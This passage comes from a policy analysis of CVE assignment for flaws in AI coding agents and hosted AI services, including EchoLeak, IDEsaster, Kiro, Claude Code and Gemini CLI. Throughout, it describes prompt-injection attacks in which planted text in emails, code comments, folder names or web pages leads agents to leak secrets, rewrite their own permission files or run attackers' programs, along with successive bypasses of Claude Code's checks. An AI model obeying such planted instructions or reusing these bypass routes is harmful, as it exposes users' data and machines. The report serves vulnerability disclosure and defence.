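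Anthropic's bounty terms would not satisfy rule 3.2.4.2 by themselves. Reporters must keep even a flaw's existence secret until Anthropic agrees to disclosure, and a request to another CNA would reveal it. Anthropic therefore needs a separate route for CVE requests without this condition. The public contact address that every CNA must provide could be that route, if people can use it without accepting the bounty terms. OpenAI seems to be in a better position, because its CVE policy restricts reporters less than its 2024 bounty rules do and gives an email address for questions about its work as a CNA.

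Microsoft announced in June 2024 that it would issue CVE identifiers for critical flaws in its cloud services even if customers had nothing to install. Google Cloud made a similar announcement that November. Both companies limited the promise to critical flaws, so they apply a severity threshold to hosted services but don't exclude them as a category.

AWS refused to assign CVE identifiers to the Amazon Q flaws of 2025 but assigned one to a later flaw. GitHub had assigned none for *Comment and Control* when Guan published it.

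### Flaws on a vendor's own servers

Microsoft followed its cloud policy with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into its office programs. The security company Aim Security found that an attacker could plant instructions in an ordinary email. If Copilot later drew on that email to answer a question, it could send confidential data to the attacker without the victim clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers and published CVE-2025-32711 in June 2025, with a CVSS score of 9.3.

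Microsoft assigned a CVE identifier to EchoLeak, a prompt injection flaw in a hosted service. OpenAI generally would not assign one to such a flaw under its own policy.

AWS made a similar choice in August 2026 over CoreBreak, a group of flaws for which AWS and Google both issued identifiers. The AWS flaw was in AgentCore, a cloud service for building and running agents. The language model is supposed to decide when an agent uses a tool, and security controls apply to that decision. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026), a logged-in user could bypass both the model and the controls by running the agent's tools directly. The damage depended on which tools the customer had connected, and an agent without tools was not at risk.

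AWS had fixed the flaw on its servers by 31 July and published the bulletin on 4 August. *CVE-2026-18830* (2026), a page from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, reproduces the record, which lists the flaw as high severity and as requiring no action from customers.

A scanner can't do much with such a record, but a customer who had connected an agent to a payment system might want to check the July logs for payments nobody requested. Without a public notice, that customer would have no reason to look. Because the service has no version numbers, AWS listed it as affected "prior to July 31, 2026". The CVE Program accepts dates in place of versions, so vendors can't argue that hosted services don't fit the format.

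### One weakness in many products

In December 2025, security researcher Ari Marzouk published IDEsaster, a study of coding tools with built-in AI. The Hacker News (2025) reported that he found more than 30 flaws in six months, in products including Cursor, Windsurf, GitHub Copilot and AWS's Kiro. The attacks combined prompt injection with legitimate features of the code editor to steal data or run an attacker's code. He was most surprised that every tool he tested was vulnerable to attacks that worked across products.

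By then, 24 of the flaws, a little under 80%, had CVE identifiers, which is a high share for attacks that rely on prompt injection. The rest were not necessarily refused identifiers, since some vendors may not have finished their work and one identifier can cover several products.

The number of identifiers depends on whether the products share the faulty code. If Tern and a rival agent both contain the same faulty code, copied from a common source, rule 4.2.13 requires them to share one identifier. If each company wrote its own code and made the same mistake, each product should get its own identifier.

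Rule 4.2.14 covers a product that is vulnerable because it relies on another product's functions or specification. Suppose both agents can edit a settings file that makes the code editor start a program. An agent can use this feature safely if it asks the user before changing the file, so each agent that fails to ask must get its own identifier. If no agent could use the feature safely, the CNA would have to assign a single identifier for the shared design. If the CNA isn't sure, it should assign separate identifiers.

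The same reasoning could apply to language models, all of which are open to prompt injection. David C's advice to limit the damage with ordinary code suggests that developers can build a reasonably safe agent on top of them. Under the rule, each agent that lacks those limits would need its own identifier and its own fix, and the 24 identifiers from IDEsaster fit this approach well. If no developer could build a safe agent, the rule would call for one identifier for the whole technology. That identifier would be of little use to the bank with ten thousand laptops, because every agent would match it and no update would fix the flaw.

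### Claude Code and two withdrawn identifiers

Claude Code probably has more CVE identifiers than any other agent from the vendors compared here. Radical Notion's tracking page, *Anthropic Vulnerabilities*, listed 39 published identifiers for Anthropic products in late August 2026, with an average CVSS score of 7.0. The security company Expel counted 50 for Claude that month and found that the vulnerabilities were all in the agent tools, especially Claude Code, and not in the models. Expel's total may be higher because it includes tools that other developers built around Claude.

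Many of the flaws are ordinary programming mistakes. The tracking site CVELogic lists CVE-2026-24052, in which Claude Code checked only whether a web address began with a trusted name, so an attacker could register a longer address that passed. In CVE-2026-21852, a malicious project could steal the user's Anthropic keys before the user had confirmed that they trusted it. vuln.today's *Anthropics* describes a flaw from June 2026 in which a project could escape Claude Code's sandbox on a Mac because of how the agent handled Git folders.

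Anthropic may assign CVE identifiers to flaws that other vendors fix without a record, as its answers to Cymulate suggest when compared with OpenAI's. A long list of CVEs therefore doesn't mean that Claude Code is less secure than its rivals.

Outsiders have also assigned CVE identifiers to flaws in Claude Code against Anthropic's wishes. On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally released Claude Code's source code. The security company Phoenix Security searched the code for flaws with the help of AI and reported three to Anthropic the same day, according to its *Claude Code leak to vulnerability*. Anthropic closed two of the reports as "informative" on 3 April.

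One of the two reports concerned a mode for automated jobs in which Claude Code doesn't ask whether the user trusts a project, so the project's settings could make it run commands. Anthropic replied that the feature worked as designed and that whoever sets up the job is responsible for deciding what to trust. The other report described an attack through environment variables, which are settings that programs inherit from the system. Anthropic replied that anyone who controls these variables can already run code.

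VulnCheck reserved an identifier for the first flaw on the day of the report and published it on 6 April. Anthropic wasn't yet a CNA, so it had no right of first refusal. VulnCheck withdrew the identifier on 29 May. The CVE Program's *CVE-2026-35022* (2026) explains that the behaviour is intended and documented, because Claude Code's built-in help warns users to run this mode only in trusted folders. VulnCheck withdrew the other identifier on grounds similar to Anthropic's, according to Tenable's *CVE-2026-35020* (2026).

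Phoenix pointed out that Git has a comparable feature, a helper program that supplies passwords, and that flaws connected with it have received seven CVE identifiers since 2020. But most of the flaws Phoenix lists are mistakes in how programs passed data to the helper or read its answers. None consists only of Git running a helper that someone has configured, so the comparison supports Anthropic's position more than Phoenix's.

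Phoenix has a better argument about automated jobs. These jobs often review changes proposed by strangers, and Phoenix says Claude Code gave them no way to verify where a project's settings came from. A warning is less useful if people can't easily follow it. Still, users have to turn this mode on, so the rule on well-documented changes to the defaults supports VulnCheck's withdrawal.

The first identifier was public for 53 days, and security teams may have spent time on it. Tenable's page still showed the other identifier as "high", with a score of 8.4, after its withdrawal. But VulnCheck could publicly correct its mistake and explain why, whereas a CNA that wrongly refuses an identifier may leave no public record to correct. This is a good argument for rule 4.4.3, provided CNAs review their doubtful assignments.

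Now that Anthropic is a CNA, Phoenix would have to ask it for an identifier before going to VulnCheck with another such report. If the flaw was still private and Anthropic denied that it was a vulnerability, Phoenix would have to open a dispute. MITRE has found that disputes over published records are more common than disputes before publication, but that could change as more AI vendors become CNAs.

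Expel also checked whether the major scanners from Tenable, Qualys and Rapid7 had published tests for the three Claude flaws it considered most likely to be exploited. It found tests for four of the nine combinations of scanner and flaw (44%). The true figure may be higher, because Expel looked at only one family of Tenable's tests and Qualys rarely makes its test numbers public.

### Whether prompt injection gets fewer identifiers

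*AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) provides the largest count of AI flaws in the catalogue. The study used a group of AI agents to sort about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025 into three categories, with some agents proposing classifications and others criticising them. Two of the categories are "adversarial AI", which covers attacks on the AI itself, such as prompt injection, and "AI supply chain", which covers traditional flaws in the software around it. The system then matched the adversarial records to a list of attack types published by NIST.

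| Category | Share of records | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| AI supply chain | 1.05% | 1,340 |
| Adversarial AI | 0.52% | 670 |
| All AI-related | 1.57% | 2,010 |

Traditional flaws outnumbered adversarial ones by two to one. Adversarial records became more common from 2024, but some of NIST's attack types remained rare.

These figures don't show that CNAs treat prompt injection more harshly. The catalogue contains only flaws that received an identifier, so nobody can calculate a refusal rate from it. AI products also contain a lot of ordinary code, and researchers have had decades to learn to find mistakes in it.

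The categories are so small that classification errors could also distort them. If the system wrongly labelled one in 400 of the records unrelated to AI as adversarial, those mistakes would account for about 315 of the 670. Maugeri recommends that future studies use full advisories and more capable models, since CVE descriptions are often brief.

Brief descriptions can also omit a model's part in an attack. AWS's *CVE-2026-12530* (2026) concerns a classic programming mistake in a software kit for building agents, which used an incomplete list of forbidden inputs when it installed extra code packages. But in a July bulletin about another flaw in the same function, AWS (2026) advised developers who couldn't update not to pass it "untrusted or model-generated input". An attacker might therefore reach the first flaw by using prompt injection to make a model produce such input, but a study that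 relies on the description would probably count the flaw as traditional.

Individual cases provide a more direct comparison, though a small and hand-picked one.

| Finding | Vendor | Attack relies on fooling a model | CVE identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, 2025 | Microsoft | Yes | Yes |
| IDEsaster, 2025 | Several | Yes | 24 for more than 30 flaws |
| Amazon Q commands and data leak, 2025 | AWS | Yes | No |
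| *Comment and Control*, 2026 | Anthropic, Google, GitHub | Yes | None by mid-April 2026 |
| Amazon Q project settings, 2026 | AWS | No | Yes |
| CoreBreak, 2026 | AWS | No | Yes |
| Claude Code keys stolen on opening a project, 2026 | Anthropic | No | Yes |
| Planted program, reported by Mindgard | Cursor | No | Yes, from VulnCheck |
| Planted program, reported by Cymulate | OpenAI | No | No |

Vendors seem to assign CVE identifiers more readily when the attack doesn't rely on manipulating a model. But prompt injection flaws can receive them too. IDEsaster alone produced more identifiers for prompt injection than all the other findings in the table combined.

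A better predictor may be whether the vendor can name a specific control that failed. A CVE record must give the type or cause of the flaw, unless the CNA doesn't know it yet, and should name the fixed version. A vendor can easily provide both if its agent used to write to a settings file without asking and now asks first, but neither if its only explanation is that the model followed instructions from an untrusted source. *Comment and Control* partly fits this pattern, since Anthropic and GitHub both pointed to the design of their agents.

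The Amazon Q flaws of 2025 are an exception, because AWS could identify both the missing confirmation step and the fixed versions, which was all it needed for a CVE record.

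## Preview and beta software and the CVE

The CVE Program has no rule specifically about previews. The closest is rule 4.2.10, under which CNAs should not assign identifiers to flaws in products that "are not and were never publicly available". Software is publicly available as soon as outsiders can get it, which may be months before general availability. The rule therefore gives a vendor no reason to refuse an identifier for a preview that anyone can download.

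### What counts as publicly available

Rule 4.2.10 makes sense for software that only its makers use. If Halden builds an agent for its own accountants and finds a flaw, it can tell them directly, and a CVE identifier would help nobody else. Even then, a CNA could still assign one, because the rule is only a recommendation.

The rule doesn't exclude abandoned products either, because of the words "were never". If Halden offers a preview for a month and then cancels it, flaws in that preview can still receive identifiers. This is sensible because some people will have kept their copies.

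Closed previews are harder to classify, since the CVE Program doesn't set a number of users at which software becomes public. A trial with 20 customers who have signed confidentiality agreements is probably private, while a preview with a waiting list that eventually admits everyone is probably public. If a CNA can't decide whether a preview is public, it should assign an identifier, as in other doubtful cases.

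A vendor could also try to exclude previews from its scope definition, the published statement of which flaws it assigns CVE identifiers to. The CVE Program allows this if the vendor names the excluded products and its Root approves. But the exclusion wouldn't keep Halden's previews out of the catalogue. Halden would only lose its right to decide first, and Ines could take her flaw to another CNA.

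Some CNAs apply stricter tests. The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation, which assigns identifiers for software in the Erlang family of programming languages, requires a flaw to exist in a "released product" and "not just in development branches". A development branch is a copy of the code in which programmers prepare the next version. In an open-source project, anyone can usually download this copy before the version is released. The foundation's test excludes mistakes that programmers make and correct between releases, when hardly anyone runs the affected code.

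A packaged preview would probably pass this test, because the vendor has released it. The foundation also considers whether an attacker could exploit the flaw in a "normal, supported configuration". A vendor that promises no support for its preview would have a better argument against a CVE on that point.

The word "beta" appears in one rejection, that of CVE-2025-43774. The identifier became public on 9 September 2025, and its record now contains only an explanation of why it was a mistake. According to CERT.hr's *CVE-2025-43774* (2025), a page from Croatia's national security response team, the flaw existed only in an unfinished feature "protected by a beta feature flag" (a switch in the code that turns part of a program on or off) and was "not exploitable in the official or public releases". vuln.today's *CVE-2025-43774* (2025) reproduces the same explanation.

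The rejection therefore depended on whether an attacker could reach the flaw in anything the public had, and the beta label alone wouldn't have justified it. A vendor that cited this case to refuse an identifier for a flaw in a public preview would be misreading it, because everyone who installs the preview gets the faulty code, usually switched on.

Vendors often ship experimental features switched off and let users turn them on. If only Halden's engineers could turn on such a feature in Tern, a flaw in it would resemble CVE-2025-43774. If any user could turn it on from a menu, the feature would be publicly available, and Halden would need another reason to refuse a CVE identifier, such as the rule on well-documented changes to the defaults.

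### The reasons vendors give

In the refusals that researchers have published, these vendors never cite preview status as a reason for not assigning a CVE identifier. OpenAI, for example, cited the user's configuration when it declined to assign one to Pillar's Docker finding.

Two of the vendors' written policies don't mention preview status. OpenAI's covers "software that we distribute" and doesn't require general availability. OpenAI could still decide that a flaw in a little-used preview isn't an "important" security issue, but it would have to base that decision on the flaw, not on the software's preview status.

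AWS's *Vulnerability Reporting* gives more detailed criteria. Amazon's CNA, which also covers AWS, assigns CVE identifiers to flaws in services that are "publicly available to customers" and in client software downloadable from Amazon's own sites. The flaw must have a CVSS score of at least 4.0. It must also either require customers to act or assess the impact, or be public or have the potential to become so. AWS used the same product classes when it opened its disclosure programme, according to The Stack's *AWS launches vulnerability disclosure program*. The programme opened before AWS released its coding editor, Kiro.

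Anthropic does use preview status openly when it sets rewards, but only for a preview's first month.

In 2025 Microsoft refused to issue a CVE identifier for a flaw in a very new product, but its reason is unknown. ITPro's *Microsoft patched a critical vulnerability in its NLWeb AI search tool* (2025) describes NLWeb, an open-source tool that lets visitors question a website through a chatbot. Microsoft had introduced it in May. On 28 May Aonan Guan, who later found the *Comment and Control* flaws, and Lei Wang reported that an outsider could read private files from a server running NLWeb, including passwords for cloud services. Microsoft fixed the code on 30 June and told Guan the next day that it would not issue an identifier.

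ITPro doesn't report a reason for the decision, and Microsoft had not answered its request for comment by publication. The tool's newness may not have been a factor. This flaw was a good candidate for a CVE identifier because people running NLWeb had to update their own copies. Guan could identify the safe versions only by naming the code change they had to include, which a busy administrator could easily overlook.

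### Kiro during its preview

Kiro is the best test of whether preview status matters, because researchers reported flaws in it both before and after general availability. It is a code editor with a built-in agent that can edit files and run commands. AWS released it in preview for macOS, Windows and Linux in July 2025 and made it generally available about four months later, on 17 November (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Swaminathan and Ilinca also date the preview to July in the product's own announcement, *Kiro is generally available*.

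Johann Rehberger tested Kiro on the day it came out. Embrace The Red's *AWS Kiro* explains that the agent could write files without asking the user, including the two files that set which commands it could run without approval and which MCP servers it would start. Text planted in a project could make Kiro change either file and then run an attacker's program when the user merely asked about the code.

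Rehberger reported this to AWS the same day, 15 July. He argued that such flaws should have a CVSS rating of at least "high" (7.0 or more). AWS released a fix in version 0.1.42 on 1 August, 17 days later. Rehberger praised the speed of the repair. He also wrote in his timeline that "No CVE was issued", but he gave no reason.

AWS included the Kiro flaw in its bulletin of 7 October 2025, along with the Amazon Q flaws. Kiro stayed in preview for another 41 days, so AWS evidently thought that preview users needed a public warning. AWS didn't explain in the bulletin why the flaw had no CVE identifier, either.

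The bulletin also shows why a structured record is useful. AWS lists the affected version of Kiro as "version 0.1.42", which contains the fix. For Amazon Q, the list correctly gives all versions below the fixed ones. Someone who checked only the list would conclude that the fixed version of Kiro was the vulnerable one. A CVE record can contain the same mistake, but it has separate fields for affected and unaffected versions, and scanner companies would have had reason to notice the error.

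AWS also wrote that the attack required "local system access to inject instructions". This is hard to reconcile with Rehberger's account. He put the instructions in a comment in a source file, and noted that they could also arrive in an uploaded image or in data returned by a tool. An attacker could publish a project containing such a comment without having access to the computers of the people who download it.

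Even on AWS's reading, the flaw would have qualified for a CVE identifier. Anyone could download Kiro, users had to install a new version, and Rehberger had made the flaw public. AWS has not published a severity score for it. But under CVSS 3.1, which AWS uses to evaluate reports, an attack with a high impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability scores 6.3, above AWS's minimum of 4.0, even if it requires local access, difficult conditions, high privileges and a user's help.

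### Kiro after general availability

AWS assigned Kiro's first known CVE identifier 53 days after the product became generally available. AWS's *CVE-2026-0830* (2026) describes an ordinary programming mistake in a feature for working with the code-hosting service GitLab. If a project contained a folder with a specially written name, Kiro could run part of that name as a command. vuln.today's *Kiro Ide* lists eight identifiers for the editor between January and September 2026. AWS has also assigned identifiers to flaws in Kiro's command-line version, including one described in AWS's *CVE-2026-9255* (2026) that let someone run tools without the user's approval.

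AWS still refused a CVE identifier for at least one flaw in this period. *When the AI Edits Its Own Trust Boundary* (Fishbein, 2026) describes the flaw, which the security companies Intezer and Kodem reported on 11 February 2026. Kiro's agent could still write to the file that listed its MCP servers, and Kiro started whatever program the file named, so hidden text on a web page could lead the agent to add an attacker's program. Kiro sometimes showed a warning and asked for approval, but it loaded the new settings whatever the user answered.

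The attack worked on Kiro's default settings within one or two attempts. In the demonstration, the user asked Kiro to fetch a page and follow its instructions, which is more trust than most people would place in an unfamiliar site. But the visible instructions were ordinary technical documentation, and the user approved only fetching the page.

HackerOne's staff discussed the report with the researchers until the end of February and passed it to AWS on 6 March. On 3 April AWS replied that the latest release contained the necessary changes, but did not give a version number. The researchers tested version 0.11.130 and confirmed that it contained the fix. Fishbein wrote on 20 July that "Amazon has decided not to issue a CVE", again without giving a reason.

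Mindgard's reports are harder to follow because its public notices contain little beyond titles and dates. Mindgard told the vendor about one flaw on 8 December 2025 (*Amazon Kiro IDE Data Exfiltration via Steering File*) and a second three days later (*Amazon Kiro IDE Data Exfiltration via Filename Prompt Injection and Kiro Powers*). The second involved Kiro Powers, a system for extending the agent. According to AVID (2026), a public catalogue of AI flaws, an attacker could put instructions in a folder's name and make Kiro send the contents of local files to the attacker's website.

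The Kiro Powers flaw had an AVID number but no CVE identifier in late August 2026. Security Arsenal's *Amazon Kiro Prompt Injection via Kiro Powers* (2026) warned on 28 August that security teams would have to check their Kiro versions by hand. CVE-2026-89332 appeared on 11 September. According to vuln.today's summary, it covers an attack in which a malicious project makes the agent point Kiro Powers at an attacker's server, which receives the user's data.

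The two descriptions are similar enough that this is probably Mindgard's flaw, although the summary doesn't name the person who reported it. If so, the identifier came 274 days after the report and more than five months after the fix in version 0.8.135. On 2 April, AWS's *CVE-2026-5429* (2026) was already recommending a later version, 0.8.140.

The table combines the researchers' accounts with AWS's bulletins and vuln.today's list. A dash marks a detail that these sources don't give.

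| Flaw in the Kiro editor | Reported | Affected versions | CVE identifier | AWS bulletin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent can change its own permissions (Rehberger) | 15 July 2025, in preview | Before 0.1.42 | None | 7 October 2025 |
| Folder names can contain commands | – | Before 0.6.18 | CVE-2026-0830 | 9 January 2026 |
| Project files get past the workspace trust check | – | 0.1.0 to 0.8.0 | CVE-2026-4295 | 17 March 2026 |
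| A colour theme's name can contain code | – | Before 0.8.140 | CVE-2026-5429 | 2 April 2026 |
| Agent can write files that run when a folder opens (Cymulate) | – | Before 0.11 | CVE-2026-10591 | 2 June 2026 |
| Other users of the same computer can read login tokens | – | Before 0.11.133 | CVE-2026-11931 | 15 June 2026 |
| Web page can make the agent add a program (Intezer and Kodem) | 11 February 2026 | 0.9.2 and 0.10.16, the versions tested | None by 20 July 2026 | – |
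| Editor runs a program planted in a project, on Windows | – | 1.0.0 to 1.0.212 | CVE-2026-18656 | 4 August 2026 |
| Agent can send data out through Kiro Powers (Mindgard) | 11 December 2025 | Before 0.8.135 if the identifier is the right one | Probably CVE-2026-89332, 11 September 2026 | – |
| Agent can write to the user's global settings folder | – | Before 1.0.242 | CVE-2026-95985, 24 September 2026 | – |

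### Whether preview status explains AWS's decisions

At first sight, preview status seems to explain whether a flaw gets a CVE identifier. The only flaw that a researcher is known to have reported during the preview has none, while AWS has since assigned identifiers to at least eight others.

But preview status can't explain two of AWS's decisions. AWS left the Amazon Q flaws in the same October bulletin without identifiers, although Amazon Q was an established product whose coding extension had more than a million downloads, according to Embrace The Red. AWS later refused an identifier for Intezer and Kodem's finding, which they reported almost three months after Kiro reached general availability.

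AWS also includes preview builds in its later records. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-4295* (2026) lists that flaw as affecting Kiro from version 0.1.0, and GCVE's *CVE-2026-10591* (2026) reproduces a record that starts at version 0. Version 0.1.42 was a preview build, so both ranges include preview software. This doesn't prove that the flaws were present from the beginning, because vendors often list every earlier version to be safe when they haven't traced when a mistake entered the code. AWS doesn't always do this. The AWS (2026) bulletin of 4 August limits the planted-program flaw to versions 1.0.0 through 1.0.212. But AWS at least doesn't leave builds out of a record merely because they were previews.

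The date of the decision explains the evidence somewhat better than the product's release status does. AWS assigned CVE identifiers to none of the agent flaws in its October 2025 bulletin but to many in 2026, so its practice may have changed over the winter. That change would explain the July 2025 case even if the product's preview status played no part, but it wouldn't explain the refusal of Intezer and Kodem's report.

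The type of attack does not explain that refusal either. In June 2026 AWS assigned CVE-2026-10591 to a flaw, reported by Cymulate, that let the agent write to files the editor later ran. AWS's *CVE-2026-10591* (2026) attributes the flaw to insufficient restrictions on Kiro's tool for writing files. Intezer and Kodem's attack used the same tool to write to a different sensitive file, and both flaws were gone by the 0.11 series. The September flaw, CVE-2026-95985, is even more similar to Intezer and Kodem's attack, because planted text leads the agent to write in the same settings folder.

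One CVE identifier could legitimately cover both Cymulate's finding and the one from Intezer and Kodem if a single fix resolved both. But under rule 4.3.3, a CNA that assigns an identifier to a reported flaw must give that identifier to the person who reported it. Fishbein published 48 days after AWS's June bulletin and does not mention receiving one, and AWS thanked only Cymulate. Intezer and Kodem may still get an identifier, as Mindgard apparently did after nine months.

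AWS has never said that it gave any weight to Kiro's preview status in July 2025, and its written criteria would not have supported doing so. But only one report from the preview is known, so nobody can rule it out.

### The effect on Kiro's users

The lack of a CVE identifier in 2025 mattered for a limited time. If vuln.today's list is complete, scanners that relied on CVE records had no entry for Kiro until 9 January 2026, 161 days after AWS released the fix for Rehberger's flaw. In that time, the bank with ten thousand laptops could have had the first preview build on some of them and received no alert from such a scanner.

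From January, the same scanner could flag those copies because CVE-2026-0830 covers every version before 0.6.18. The scanner would report a different flaw, but the bank would still know to update, and the update would fix both. A later identifier can therefore make up for an earlier refusal, as long as the vendor finds another flaw, assigns it an identifier, and lists the old versions as affected.

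Users exposed to Intezer and Kodem's attack had a shorter gap, of 60 days. AWS told the researchers on 3 April that it had fixed the flaw, but no published CVE covered the versions on which the attack had worked, 0.9.2 and 0.10.16, until 2 June, when AWS published one for Cymulate's flaw. Until then, security teams had no CVE to give them a reason to update quickly. Even afterwards, they couldn't have known from the CVE that a web page was enough to start an attack, because AWS described Cymulate's flaw as taking effect when someone opened a folder. A team might therefore have warned its programmers about unfamiliar projects but not unfamiliar websites.

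### Antigravity's early months

Google launched Antigravity as a public preview in November 2025, the same month Kiro left preview. Hacktron found Antigravity's file-writing flaw within weeks, and Google's bounty site listed data theft and code execution through the browser agent as known issues.

Preview users can learn more from a list of known issues than from a preview label. Someone who read Google's list in November could learn that a web page might steal their data and decide not to let the agent browse. But users had to find the list on a site meant for security researchers, and vulnerability scanners don't check such pages. AWS gave Kiro's early users nothing comparable until its October bulletin.

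Google's list governs only rewards, so it also doesn't show how the company decides on CVE identifiers. The CVE Program recommends an identifier whether or not a fix exists, so "known issue" would be a poor reason to refuse one. People who use software with a public, unrepaired flaw must assess the risk themselves, and rule 4.2.2.2 covers that situation. Google could reasonably object to assigning an identifier to prompt injection in general, but data theft through a particular browser agent is specific enough to describe in a CVE record.

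Google later fixed some flaws in Antigravity and declined to patch two others, saying they were difficult to exploit. These decisions also do not suggest that Google exempted Antigravity because it was a preview.

### Whether previews should be exempt

The main argument for an exemption is that previews change quickly. A vendor that releases a new build every few days may introduce a flaw and remove it within the same week. A CVE record for that flaw would take up staff time and lengthen a queue that NIST has already stopped trying to clear, for a version that few people still have. Vendors also release previews partly so that outsiders will find their mistakes. If every mistake leaves a permanent public record, some vendors may prefer to test in private, where fewer people can look for flaws.

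Preview users have also accepted that the software is unfinished, and many receive repairs without doing anything. OSV's *GHSA-8q5r-mmjf-575q*, for example, is an advisory about Anthropic's Claude Code Action, which runs Claude Code in automated jobs on GitHub. A project can follow either a fixed version of the tool or a moving label such as "beta", which the vendor can point at a newer release. The advisory tells users on a fixed version to update and deals separately with those on moving labels. Projects that followed "beta" could get the repair automatically, while more cautious ones that had chosen a fixed version remained exposed until they updated.

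That example also shows the argument's weakness, because a vendor can't assume every copy updates itself. In October 2025, AWS told Kiro's users to upgrade to the latest application, which would have been unnecessary if the updates had reached everyone.

The short life of a preview doesn't justify an exemption either. The CVE Program recommends identifiers even for products that vendors no longer fix, because people keep running old software. It marks these records with a special tag. People keep running outdated preview builds too, and vendors may support those even less.

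A warning that software is unfinished is also too vague to show that users consented to a particular danger. Most people would expect a preview to crash or lose a setting, but few would expect it to let a comment in someone else's code run a program on their computer. The label doesn't reduce the potential damage, since an agent in preview works on real projects with real passwords.

An exemption would also be difficult to apply, because a program's version number may not show whether it is a preview. Programmers usually give unfinished software numbers below 1.0. Kiro reached general availability in November 2025, but its releases still had numbers such as 0.11 the following spring. An administrator who found version 0.5 of Kiro on a laptop would have to look up its release date to know whether the exemption applied. A vendor could also extend the exemption indefinitely by keeping the preview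 label.

The strongest argument for an exemption applies only to previews that the vendor can repair everywhere at once. If Halden tested a version of Tern that ran entirely on Halden's servers, repaired a flaw within an hour and found from its logs that nobody had exploited it, users would have nothing to install and little to investigate. Rule 4.2.2.2 already covers this case through its conditions on harm and on other people's need to act. The same argument would apply to a finished product on the same servers, so it doesn't justify an exemption specifically for previews.

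## Fixes that close only part of a flaw

Users may still be at risk after they update, even if the vendor has accepted the report, paid for it and published a CVE identifier. A partial fix blocks the reported attack but leaves in place its cause or another route to the same harm. AWS, for example, has had to stop Kiro's agent from writing to one sensitive file after another.

Agents are prone to partial fixes because they offer many routes to the same harm. Suppose Tern has three commands that can read a password file and four ways to send data off the machine. An attacker who has planted text in a project can combine them in 12 ways. If Halden blocks one of the reading commands, eight combinations remain. If it also blocks one of the ways to send data, six remain. If Tern can't open the password file, none remain, whatever text the model reads.

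### What different repairs leave open

The quickest repair is to block the input or command in the report. Halden could filter out Ines's sentence or forbid the exact command it triggered. This works when there are only a few dangerous inputs and the developers know all of them. It usually fails against planted text, because an attacker can keep rewording the sentence. It often fails against commands too, because ordinary programs have many options and a single one can make a harmless command dangerous. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) describes a version of Claude Code with 23 checks against this kind of attack. Elad Meged, a founding engineer at the security company Novee, got past all of them and ran code on the machine. A list of permitted commands is safer than a list of forbidden ones, because anything the developers forgot stays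 blocked, but each permitted command still has to be harmless with every option.

An approval prompt leaves the dangerous action available but asks the user first. AWS added one to Amazon Q in July 2025. Such a prompt works if code outside the model always triggers it and someone is there to read it. In an automated job on GitHub, nobody is there to read it. Users who are present often turn the prompts off. Praetorian, a security company, writes that many heavy users of Claude Code run it in a mode that skips the prompts.

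Vendors can reduce prompts by offering a "don't ask again" option, but this can create a new leak. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports that Claude Code stored secrets in a file on the programmer's machine to remember such choices, and that some of those files ended up in public projects. The security company Apiiro found 1,122 secrets in these files and another 1,160 in related places, such as shared settings files, the projects' change histories and saved chats with the agent.

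Changing a default protects users who update, even if they have never heard of the flaw, unless they switch the old behaviour back on or their own settings override the default. Vendors hesitate to change defaults because customers' existing setups may stop working. Google took that risk after Meged showed that an attacker could steal secrets through Gemini CLI in an automated job. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, reports that Google gave the flaw a CVSS score of 10.0, the maximum, and changed the agent's rules on what to trust when no person is present. Google labelled this a breaking change, meaning that customers may have to adjust their jobs.

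A warning in the documentation doesn't change the software. It may be all a vendor can offer when the weakness is in a customer's own configuration, but people who have already set up the agent may not see it, as with Anthropic's advice after *Comment and Control*.

In response to Meged, OpenAI repaired its own project but only warned customers who had built their own jobs the same way. In OpenAI's project, Codex worked in two stages that shared a folder, and text planted during the first stage could steer the more powerful second stage. OpenAI split the stages into isolated jobs and documented the instructions file involved as untrusted. Underhill warns that other organisations with similar multi-stage jobs may still be vulnerable, so Witts's statement that the vendors have patched all the vulnerabilities is more accurate for OpenAI's project than for its customers' jobs.

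The most reliable repair is to remove a permission that the attack needs. A job that sorts bug reports doesn't need the key for publishing new releases. Without the key, a model that an attacker has tricked can't leak it, and nobody has to predict what the attacker will write. Many existing jobs were set up without this precaution. Microsoft (2026) explains that GitHub Actions was meant for predictable work such as running tests and releasing software, whereas an agent can treat ordinary language as an instruction. Removing a permission fails if the agent has another one that leads to the same harm, as happened with Claude Code.

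### Three rounds of repairs to Claude Code

Meged tested agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in their default configurations on the vendors' own GitHub projects, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026). The vendors therefore couldn't attribute the results to a customer's mistake. Meged found a flaw in the Claude Code Action, which runs Claude Code in automated GitHub jobs, then a second after Anthropic patched the first, and a third after Anthropic patched the second.

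The first flaw let Meged run code despite the 23 checks. Anthropic then removed the agent's access to the command shell, a much stronger fix than adding a 24th check. But the agent could still read files without asking, and Meged used that access to extract secrets. After another patch, Meged found a third method, sending data out through a website that Claude Code could visit without approval.

Anthropic closed the third route in Claude Code 2.1.163. Snyk's *Covert Storage Channel Affecting @anthropic-ai/claude-code package* (2026) dates the disclosure to 17 June and credits Novee. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) reproduces the official record, which rates the flaw medium severity and lists every version from 0.2.54 until the fix as affected. Claude Code had approved the whole website in advance, including pages that strangers controlled. Restricting the agent's tools didn't protect users.

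The earlier patches failed to close the third route, but they didn't create it. The website had been on the approved list since version 0.2.54, long before Anthropic began these repairs. Rankiteo's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google*, a summary of Help Net Security's reporting, claims that each patch inadvertently exposed new places to attack, which is almost certainly wrong for this flaw.

Anthropic and Meged seem to have disagreed about how many problems there were. Anthropic paid a bounty for each of the three reports. Under its May 2026 policy, it pays only one bounty for several flaws with the same cause, so it presumably saw three causes. Meged saw one design problem, in which Claude Code marks something as safe at one stage and a later component uses it with more power than the original check allowed for. Meged warned that paying for each bypass could hide this problem.

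Both views are reasonable. The flaws needed separate code changes, but after the second report Anthropic might have found the third flaw itself by listing everything Claude Code does without asking and tracing where the results could go. Meged recommends a similar audit to companies that deploy agents.

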